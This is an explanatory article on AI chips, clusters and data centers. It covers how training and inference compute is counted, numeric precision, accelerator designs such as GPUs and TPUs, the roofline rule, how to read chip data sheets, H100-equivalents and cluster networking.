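# AI accelerators, AI clusters and AI data centers: what they are and why AI development depends on AI chips

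## What work does an AI model give a computer?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies wire thousands of them together into AI clusters and house the clusters in AI data centers, which supply power and cooling. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calls them "the most important physical input to the training and deployment of AI systems". Whether this is right depends first on the arithmetic AI models require, which is simple but enormous in quantity.

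### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

To a computer, a language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The largest model in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers about 3.94 characters of English text on average. In the largest model, the computer turns each token into a vector (a row of 16,384 numbers) and passes it through 126 layers, each of which transforms the vector using its own parameters. The final output is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

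Training sets the model's parameters, which start out more or less random. In the first stage, called pre-training, the computer runs real text through the model, compares the predicted next tokens with the actual ones, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more likely. Meta pre-trained a model on 15.6 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 16 million. A shorter post-training stage then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding.

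Inference is the use of a finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The computer runs the model on the user's text to produce one new token, appends that token to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

### Counting a matrix multiplication

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, the computer takes each row of the left one and each column of the right one, multiplies the paired numbers and adds up the products:

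$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot5+2\cdot7&1\cdot6+2\cdot8\\3\cdot5+4\cdot7&3\cdot6+4\cdot8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

This takes eight multiplications and four additions. Each is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large or small values. The example is also a tiny model layer, in which the two rows on the left are two tokens and the four numbers on the right are the layer's parameters. Every parameter is used in exactly one multiplication per token.

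Multiplying an $a \times b$ matrix by a $b \times c$ matrix takes exactly $abc$ multiplications and $a(b-1)c$ additions. Engineers round the total up to $2abc$, which counts one addition for every multiplication. In the toy case, this gives 16 operations instead of 12, which is a third too high. But when $b$ is 16,384, as in Llama 3, the error is only about one part in 33,000.

Each feed-forward matrix in a Llama 3 layer has 16,384 by 53,248 numbers, or 872 million parameters. Models of this design have three such matrices per layer, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind. Across 126 layers, these matrices contain 330 billion parameters, about four-fifths of the model's total. Other steps, such as rescaling the vectors between layers, need computation that grows only in proportion to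 the vector's length, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), while the computation for the matrix work grows roughly with the square of that length.

### Why the work splits up so well

None of the four results above depends on another, so four people could work out 19, 22, 43 and 50 at the same time without communicating. When the matrices are thousands of numbers wide, the result has millions of entries that can be computed independently. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) treats only the addition within each entry as inherently serial, and even there a chip can compute partial sums in parallel and combine them afterwards. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes how software on a GPU divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles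 and assigns each tile to a separate unit of the chip.

Larger matrices also require more calculation for each number fetched. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 means fetching 2 million numbers and doing 2 billion operations on them, or 1,000 operations per number. At 10,000 by 10,000, the ratio is 10,000. A chip therefore spends less of its time waiting for data when the matrices are larger. How To Scale Your Model calls this property extremely unusual and says it is a large part of why model designers favour matrix multiplication.

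Some of the work has to happen in order. A layer cannot start on a token until the previous layer has finished with it. In inference, each new token also has to wait for the one before it, so the large matrix multiplication shrinks to a matrix times a single vector, and each weight loaded from memory gets much less reuse. Training doesn't have the second constraint because the whole text is known in advance, so thousands of tokens can go through a layer together.

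### Two rules of thumb

Two short formulas give the size of the job. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out both of them in an early and influential form. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens:

$$\text{inference} \approx 2N \text{ FLOP per token} \qquad\qquad \text{training} \approx 6ND \text{ FLOP in total}$$

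The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter requires per token. Running text through the model in this way is called a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed a little. It starts at the last layer and moves towards the first. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives the cost for one layer. Write the layer as $y = xW^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ the parameters and $L$ the error. The backward pass then needs two products:

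$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,W \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)^{\top} x$$

The left-hand product passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the right-hand product gives the correction for this layer's parameters. Each takes as much computation as the original multiplication, 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the whole training step, including the forward pass, takes 6.

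The ratio of 4 to 2 is typical but can vary. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla put the possible range for backward to forward work between 1:1 and 3:1. The first layer needs only one backward product because it has no earlier layer to send a signal to. With tiny batches, updating the parameters also becomes a significant part of the work. Neither effect matters in large models, which have many layers and large batches. Adam, a common update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter once per batch, while the forward and backward passes over a batch of 16 million tokens take about 96 million FLOP per parameter.

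Take a model of 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. It is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Training it needs

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

and inference then takes $4 \times 10^{11}$, or 400 billion, FLOP per token. This model is hypothetical, but its size is realistic, and it will serve as the standard example from here on.

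Many recent models are sparse instead. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few, so $N$ must count only the parameters active for a token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. For its 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the work 33-fold. The table compares the example with that model, Llama 3 and three smaller models for which *UberWeb* (2026) lists estimates.

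| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion (of 1.6 trillion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| The standard example | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 |
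| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Meta's own figure for Llama 3 405B is also 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same formula. The largest runs use far more compute than those in the table. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 20 times the standard example.

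Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The comparisons between tokens involve no parameters, so $N$ doesn't account for them, and the work they take per token grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates this extra work in training, as a fraction of the work already counted, as the text length divided by eight times the vector length. For Llama 3 that is about 6% at the 8,192 tokens of its standard pre-training, and it would reach 100% near 131,000 tokens. At a million tokens, plain attention would take much more work than everything else, which is why DeepSeek redesigned it.

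In post-training by reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, compared with 6 for an ordinary training step, because it adds one forward pass to generate the answer and another through a reference copy of the model.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and precision

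FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Adding chips to a training run shortens it without changing the number of operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. One H100 running constantly at that peak would take about 384 years to train the standard example, so developers use thousands at once.

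Notation in the literature is inconsistent. Meta's Llama 3 paper uses "FLOPs" for the total work of training and "TFLOPs/GPU" for a speed, in trillions of FLOP per second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also gives totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is an amount of work, despite the "/s" in its name. It is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The standard example takes roughly 278,000 petaflop/s-days.

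A speed in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller and there is less data to move. Epoch AI reports that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Lower precision doesn't change the FLOP count of a training run, but it does reduce the memory needed. The parameters of the standard example take up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits, 200 at 8 bits and 100 at 4 bits.

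Over the past decade, developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Meta trained Llama 3 mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, but used 32 bits to add up the corrections to the parameters, where rounding errors would accumulate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database suggests that by 2026 most of the largest training runs used 8-bit numbers, while 4-bit integers were more likely in inference.

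Training in 4 bits works in experiments. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format, had an error close to that of the same model trained in 8 bits throughout training. A later comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), found that some layers still need higher precision to preserve the model's accuracy. Using fewer bits increases speed only if the chip has circuits for them. DeepSeek stores most of its V4 model's expert parameters in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, which current hardware does no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. There is little room to go below 4 bits because such formats can represent very few values.

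### From chip to campus

The hardware for this work comes in levels of increasing size. The largest levels overlap, because a building can hold several clusters and a cluster can span several buildings.

- Chip: one AI accelerator with its own memory, 80 gigabytes in the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.
- Server: a machine with several AI chips and a few ordinary processors to direct them. Meta's had eight GPUs and two ordinary processors.
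- Rack: a cabinet of servers. Meta's racks held 16 GPUs, and Nvidia's newer NVL72 packs 72 into a cabinet a little over two metres tall.
- Cluster: racks on a shared network, so that their chips can work on one job. Meta's had about 24,000 GPUs, and Llama 3 ran on up to 16,000 of them.
- Building: the structure around the racks, with its power supply and cooling. Meta's whole cluster stood in one.
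- Campus: a group of nearby buildings with a common owner or operator. Epoch AI counts such a group as a single AI data center, usually if the buildings are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them.

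## What is an AI accelerator?

Nvidia's H100 is an AI accelerator by anyone's definition. People disagree about whether the term also covers phone processors, server processors with some AI circuits added, and chips that only run trained models, mostly because they wrote their definitions for different purposes.

### Three definitions

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) for officials weighing export controls. The paper defines AI chips as chips that are fast and efficient at AI calculations "at the expense of low efficiency and speed for other calculations". This includes GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture) and ASICs (chips with circuits fixed for one kind of work) designed for AI.

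Nvidia's figures show this trade-off. The H100, from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, and the Rubin GPU, Nvidia's flagship in 2026, performs 17,500 trillion, almost nine times as many. Over the same period, the speed of the general-purpose circuits on 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, fell slightly, from 34 trillion FLOP/s to 33 trillion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) defines AI accelerators for a dataset of 500 machines that could train large models. It includes any chip in an existing database of machine-learning hardware. Any other chip must support a precision common in training, such as 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integers. It must also have circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or something comparably fast, and have already been used to train a notable model.

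Engineers use the term "AI accelerator" most broadly. *Ai Accelerators*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, covers any specialised processor that does AI arithmetic faster and with less energy per operation than a general-purpose central processing unit (CPU). This includes some processors in phones, cars and industrial sensors, and even neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi, which compute with streams of spikes instead of matrix multiplications.

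| Chip | CSET | Pilz and colleagues | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI core in a phone processor | Yes | No | Yes |
| FPGA set up for AI | Yes | Only if in the hardware database | Yes |
| Neuromorphic chip | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Data-center chip used only for inference | Yes | Only if in the hardware database | Yes |
| Server CPU with matrix units | No | Usually no | Doubtful |

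CPUs are harder to classify. Intel's Xeon server processors have had matrix units since 2023, and these handle 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Most Xeons use ordinary memory and so fail Pilz and colleagues' bandwidth test, but the Xeon Max also has HBM, so only its training record excludes it. CSET excludes CPUs but counts an AI core that shares a piece of silicon with a CPU, which is similar to a matrix unit inside a CPU. CSET's trade-off is a better guide here than its list of families. A Xeon with matrix units still runs databases and web servers well, because Intel gave up little to add them.

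Pilz and colleagues' test has a different weakness when applied to inference chips. Amazon announced its Trainium3SR on 1 December 2026 to speed up inference, as Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. Schilling (2026), in *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, calls it an SRAM chip, after the fast memory on the processor itself. Pilz and colleagues' wording allows fast memory other than HBM, but a chip used only for inference will never train a notable model, however many a data center holds. Their test suits a study of training machines but would undercount AI chips in general.

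Chips in phones and cars contribute almost nothing to training or serving the largest models, so "AI chip" below means a data-center chip. Laws instead use numerical thresholds to define which chips they cover.

### One multiplication, from memory and back

Suppose AMD's MI455X, a GPU launched in July 2026, multiplies a batch of tokens by one of Llama 3's feed-forward matrices, which takes up 1.74 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

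1. The parameters start in HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The MI455X has 12 stacks holding 432 gigabytes and delivering 23.3 terabytes per second, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*. Much of that speed comes from width. Each stack has a 2,048-bit connection, so 24,576 bits can travel side by side.
2. They move into a cache on the processor. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* gives its size as 192 megabytes and its speed as 54 terabytes per second. The matrix is nine times too big for it, so the software sends the matrix through in pieces.
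3. Each of the chip's 256 processing blocks takes responsibility for one rectangular tile of the result at a time. It copies the parameters and token data for that tile into its own 320-kilobyte store, and from there into registers, the tiny memories next to the arithmetic circuits.
4. The matrix units multiply small blocks of numbers and add the products to running totals, which stay in place until the tile is complete.
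5. The finished tile goes back out to the cache or to HBM, where the next step of the model picks it up.

The layers of memory let the chip fetch a number once and use it many times. For a tile of 256 by 256 results, a processing block fetches 256 numbers from each matrix at every step and uses them for 65,536 multiplications and as many additions, or 128 FLOP per byte fetched. To reach its peak of 5,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, the MI455X has to do about 93 FLOP for each byte that comes out of the cache, so tiles of this size are large enough to keep it busy, but much smaller ones would leave it waiting for data.

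Accelerators use HBM because on-chip memory is far too small to hold a large model. In 2020, CSET mentioned storing an entire AI algorithm on one chip as a way to speed up memory access, but the standard example needs 100 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Google's TPU 8i, which had the most on-chip memory of any TPU when it launched in April 2026, has 384 megabytes. The example doesn't fit in the 80 gigabytes of HBM on an H100 either, which is one reason that even inference with a large model usually needs several chips.

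### Tensor cores and systolic arrays

GPUs were originally designed to compute many pixels at once, and Nvidia's data-center GPUs still contain thousands of small general-purpose arithmetic units. Nvidia has added tensor cores, circuits that use a single instruction to multiply small blocks from two matrices and add the result to a running total. An ordinary unit needs a separate instruction for each multiply-and-add. An H100's ordinary units reach 67 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, while its tensor cores reach 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. Lower precision accounts for perhaps a factor of two of that gap, and the specialised circuits account for most of the rest.

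Nvidia's GPUs use extra silicon and energy to be flexible. Their schedulers, caches and general-purpose units take up room that could hold more multipliers, and every H100 also has seven video decoders and seven JPEG decoders. Programmers can run almost any parallel calculation on these GPUs. IEEE credits this programmability for the GPU's dominance in training, since researchers can try a new model design without waiting for new hardware. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has also been available since 2007.

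Google's TPU gets its speed from a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. The 2 by 2 multiplication from the previous section shows how it works. Each cell holds one parameter, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. Token values enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock tick, while partial sums move down. The second value of each token enters the bottom row one tick after the first value enters the top row, so it meets the partial sum from the same token.

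| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1·5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3·5 = 15 | 1·6 = 6 | 2·7 + 5 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3·6 = 18 | 4·7 + 15 = **43** | 2·8 + 6 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4·8 + 18 = **50** |

The array fetches each token value once, uses it in every cell of a row, and never writes a partial sum to memory. A larger grid saves more memory accesses but wastes more capacity on small jobs. In this example, the cells are idle for half of the 16 available slots. With 1,000 tokens instead of two, the same grid would take 1,002 ticks and be almost fully busy, but a grid 256 cells wide would take 1,510 ticks unless another job followed immediately. A matrix narrower than the grid also leaves whole columns idle.

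A systolic array multiplies matrices but cannot do the rest of a model's work. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a separate unit called SparseCore, which handles irregular memory lookups in the TPU 8t, a chip Google built mainly for pre-training. Another unit handles steps such as rescaling vectors, which Google tries to run at the same time as the matrix multiplications. The TPU 8i, for inference and post-training, replaces the SparseCores with a circuit that combines results from different cores. Google has stopped trying to make one chip that suits everything, though each of these chips can also do the other's work.

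Amazon's Trainium3 also has separate engines for matrix, vector and single-number arithmetic and for communication, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. AMD's chips are GPUs with matrix units, like Nvidia's. Huawei designed its Ascend chips specifically for AI, around a matrix unit it calls a cube. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Pilz and colleagues point out that Chinese chips may fall short of their theoretical performance without software as mature as CUDA, so the Ascend chips' peak speeds may overstate their actual performance by an unknown amount.

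GPUs, known for flexibility, and ASICs, known for rigidity, differ less than they once did. In Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the matrix units process 16-bit numbers about 30 times as fast as the ordinary units process 32-bit numbers, so for AI work a modern GPU is largely a matrix processor with a general-purpose processor around it.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

All of these designs can run short of data. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a chip does for each byte it moves to or from HBM. A chip can load the next tile while it multiplies the current one, so whichever activity is slower sets the pace:

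$$\text{achievable speed} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{intensity})$$

Engineers call this the roofline rule because its graph climbs in a straight slope and then runs flat. The H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The corner of its roofline is therefore at

$$\frac{989 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 295\ \text{FLOP per byte}$$

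Memory bandwidth limits the H100 when a computation performs fewer than 295 FLOP per byte moved, and arithmetic speed limits it when the computation performs more. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion FLOP. At 16 bits per number, the two matrices and their product take up 6 megabytes, so the multiplication performs 333 FLOP per byte, just above the threshold. For 500 by 500 matrices, the ratio halves to 167, and the H100 can reach at most 56% of its peak speed.

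In a language model, intensity depends mostly on how many tokens share each fetched parameter. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOP per token, so the intensity in FLOP per byte roughly equals the number of tokens. The table applies this rule to an H100 and the Llama 3 matrix, counting the token data as well as the parameters.

| Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte | Speed limit (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
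|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 107 | 11% |
| 100 | 99 | 332 | 34% |
| 303 | 296 | 989 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 4,953 | 989 | 100% |

Processing a single text of 8,192 tokens, the standard length in Llama 3's pre-training, involves far more than enough arithmetic per byte loaded from HBM for arithmetic speed to be the limit. Producing one token at a time for one user leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, which greatly affects the cost of serving. Real programs perform below these limits because the rule assumes that each number crosses the HBM connection only once and that loading and multiplying overlap perfectly.

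An H100 needs the same number of tokens at 8 bits as at 16. Its peak doubles, which moves the corner to 591 FLOP per byte, but the intensity also doubles because each parameter takes one byte instead of two.

Based on Gupta and Mugazambi's figures, the TPU 8t must process about 480 tokens per fetched parameter to reach its 4-bit peak, and the TPU 8i about 290. The 8i has less computing speed and more memory bandwidth, which makes sense for a chip that will often work on small batches. In other chips, computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. Rubin has nearly nine times the H100's 8-bit speed but less than six times its bandwidth. Amazon expects its Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, to have ten times the computing speed of Trainium3 and five times the bandwidth, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). If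 both computing speeds refer to the same precision, Trainium4 will need twice as many tokens per fetched parameter as Trainium3 to reach its peak.

### How to read a data sheet

As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, and the H100 is exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Newer chips gain more from the same step. Rubin becomes 4.4 times as fast and AMD's MI455X 4 times as fast, because their designers have put most of the added circuitry into low precision. A developer who stays with 16-bit training therefore gets much less speed from these chips than the headline figures suggest.

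Advertised speeds can also mislead by assuming sparsity. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications if the developer has first set two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. Few developers do this in training, but Nvidia has long advertised the resulting speed. Its H100 page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Speeds without sparsity, called dense speeds, are half as high, according to a footnote in the H100 data sheet. The dense 16-bit speed is therefore about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The same number appears on the H100 page, but as the speed with sparsity for TF32, a format with less precision than ordinary 32-bit numbers. The two speeds match because TF32 runs at half the speed of 16-bit formats and sparsity doubles it.

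Halving a chip's sparse speed doesn't always give its dense speed. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 50,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s for inference, which it marks as sparse, and 35,000 trillion for training, which it marks as dense. Jon Peddie Research compares the 50,000 trillion with 40,000 trillion for AMD's MI455X, which makes Rubin look 25% faster. But AMD lists its sparse speeds separately, so the fair comparison is between the two dense speeds. These are 35,000 trillion for Rubin and 40,300 trillion for the MI455X, which makes the MI455X 15% faster.

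A product sold as one GPU can contain several chips. A Rubin GPU has two processor dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as a factory can print in one go, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra Next Gen Vera CPUs Next Year*. Nvidia counts 12 chips in the package, including the memory stacks, but sells it as one GPU. The MI455X has eight compute dies and also counts as one. Nvidia first named its Rubin rack NVL144, after the number of dies, then went back to NVL72, after the number of packages. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on supercomputer hardware, found it unclear which name was correct. The hardware was the same under both names, so someone who took 144 as the number of GPUs would count twice as many as there are.

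The word "superchip" causes similar confusion. A GB200, from the generation before Rubin, is a superchip that combines two B200 GPUs with a CPU. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who write of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs, not 50,000 superchips, which would contain 100,000 GPUs. It checks each case against other evidence.

Early specifications can also change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2, which is 13% less.

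The table gives dense speeds in thousands of trillions of FLOP/s (petaflop/s). The Trainium3 speed comes from Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), which lists 362 petaflop/s for 144 chips. A dash means the manufacturer's figures used here don't include that precision.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | HBM (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
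| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 432 | 23.3 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 |
| Google TPU 8i | – | – | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | 2.5 | – | 144 | 4.9 |

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also lists an 8i Max, with twice the compute and bandwidth of the 8i, as coming soon.

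### H100-equivalents

With chips this different, a bare count of them says little about how much computing a company has. Epoch AI therefore converts its estimates into H100-equivalents (H100e), using the dense 8-bit speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

One Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100 equivalents (H100e), an MI455X as 10.2 and a Trainium3 as 1.3. By this measure, 1,000 Rubins count as the same amount of compute as 6,960 Trainium3s.

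The choice of 8 bits strongly affects the comparison. At 16 bits, a Rubin is equivalent to four H100s in computing speed. At 4 bits, it is equivalent to nearly 18, because the H100 has no 4-bit circuits and would have to run the job at its 8-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speed for their trends because 8-bit figures would overstate the practical power of machines from the early 2020s, when 8-bit training was not yet widespread. Epoch AI's choice fits current training better, but any single precision will distort comparisons across chip generations.

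The formula doesn't include memory. A Rubin has 8.8 times the computing power of an H100 but only 3.6 times the HBM capacity. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is skewed even further, but toward memory. It has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, yet Pilz and colleagues report that it performs comparably in some inference work because of its high memory bandwidth. This follows from the roofline rule, since work far below the corner can't use extra computing power. Pilz and colleagues recommend judging machines by FLOP/s for training and by bytes per second for inference.

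A chip's theoretical speed also doesn't account for its software. AMD's MI300X had a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training.

The H100e figure is also the same for 10,000 chips in separate boxes and 10,000 chips on a fast network, although only the networked chips can efficiently train a large model together. Pilz and colleagues still included poorly connected machines in their dataset, partly because owners can install a better network later. They estimate that a new network costs roughly 10–20% as much as the whole machine.

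## What is an AI cluster, and how are its chips connected?

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Training a large model puts the heaviest load on that network because the chips have to combine their results after every batch of text. An ordinary office network is too slow for this, so chips connected only by one are not a training cluster, even if they share a building.

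### GPU clusters and AI supercomputers

Epoch AI uses "GPU cluster" more loosely, for a large number of accelerators on one continuous campus. It reserves "AI supercomputer" for a GPU cluster whose accelerators also share high-bandwidth links. Its database of more than 500 systems grew out of Pilz and colleagues' study. Epoch AI first called the database "AI Supercomputers" and later renamed it "GPU clusters" to reflect its broad coverage.

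Pilz and colleagues used the looser definition because owners almost never publish a machine's network layout, so they couldn't test whether its chips were well enough connected. They considered limiting a system to a single building, a campus, or a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or setting no limit as long as the system could train large models. A single-building limit would split up chips that a fast network joins across several buildings. A fixed distance requires exact locations, and testing whether a system could train large models requires the missing network data. They chose the campus, and marked 20 entries as possibly spread over several sites and 8 as probably spread over several sites.

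When it starts operating, a system must also have at least 1% of the peak speed of the largest known system. In January 2019 the largest was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, so about 276 V100s were enough to qualify. By March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, and the threshold had risen to about 2,000 H100s. A fixed threshold would have included many minor systems in later years or excluded most of the early ones.

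For systems built after 2024, Epoch AI's database now uses a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI projects 1.1 million H100e for the Colossus 2 site in July 2026. If the leading system were that large, the old rule would set the minimum at 11,000 H100e.

### The scale-up network

The chips in a cluster are divided into small groups, with much faster links within each group than between groups. Engineers call the links within a group the scale-up network and the links between groups the scale-out network.

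For years the standard group was a server with eight GPUs. *DGX A100 SUPERPOD*, a 2020 talk by Houston, Nvidia's chief architect for AI systems, describes one. Six switch chips connect its eight A100 GPUs to each other, and two ordinary processors with a total of 128 cores run the machine. Each GPU has its own 200 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) network card for traffic to other servers. Nvidia built its Selene supercomputer from 280 of these servers, or 2,240 GPUs. Nvidia still sells eight-GPU servers, now with Rubin chips.

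Nvidia's NVL72 extends the group to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Nine trays of switches connect them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and data can pass between any two GPUs through a single switch. Nvidia lists 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each Rubin GPU's connection, counting both directions, although in January 2026 it announced 3.6 TB/s. The rack's internal connections use about 5,000 copper cables with a total length of two miles, according to Lockwood. Copper is cheap and needs little power, but at these speeds it only works over a few metres, which is one reason the group ends at the edge of the rack.

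Google's groups, called pods, are much larger. A pod of its TPU 8t training chips has 9,600 chips and two petabytes of shared memory. Lockwood describes its layout as a three-dimensional torus, which can be pictured as a block of chips in rows, columns and layers. Each chip connects to six neighbours, two in each dimension, and the chips on each face of the block connect to those on the opposite face. Data for a distant chip travels from neighbour to neighbour.

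A torus can grow without giving any chip more links, but data then has to travel farther. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is half the block's length away in each dimension, because data can go either way around. The longest route is therefore 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Tom's Hardware reports the same figure for 1,024 chips and says Boardfly, Google's newer layout for the TPU 8i, cuts it to seven. Boardfly joins four-chip blocks into groups of 32 chips with copper, then connects up to 36 groups through optical switches. Boardfly suits mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send a token to an expert on any other chip. A torus works best when most of the traffic is between neighbours.

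Huawei also builds groups larger than a rack, such as its 2025 CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend chips. But large groups don't guarantee a large total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### The scale-out network

Racks and pods exchange data through switches that use either InfiniBand, a standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centers. No single switch has enough ports for a whole cluster, so engineers arrange switches in layers. Each bottom switch connects to some GPUs and to several switches in the layer above. Engineers call this switch tree a Clos network or fat tree.

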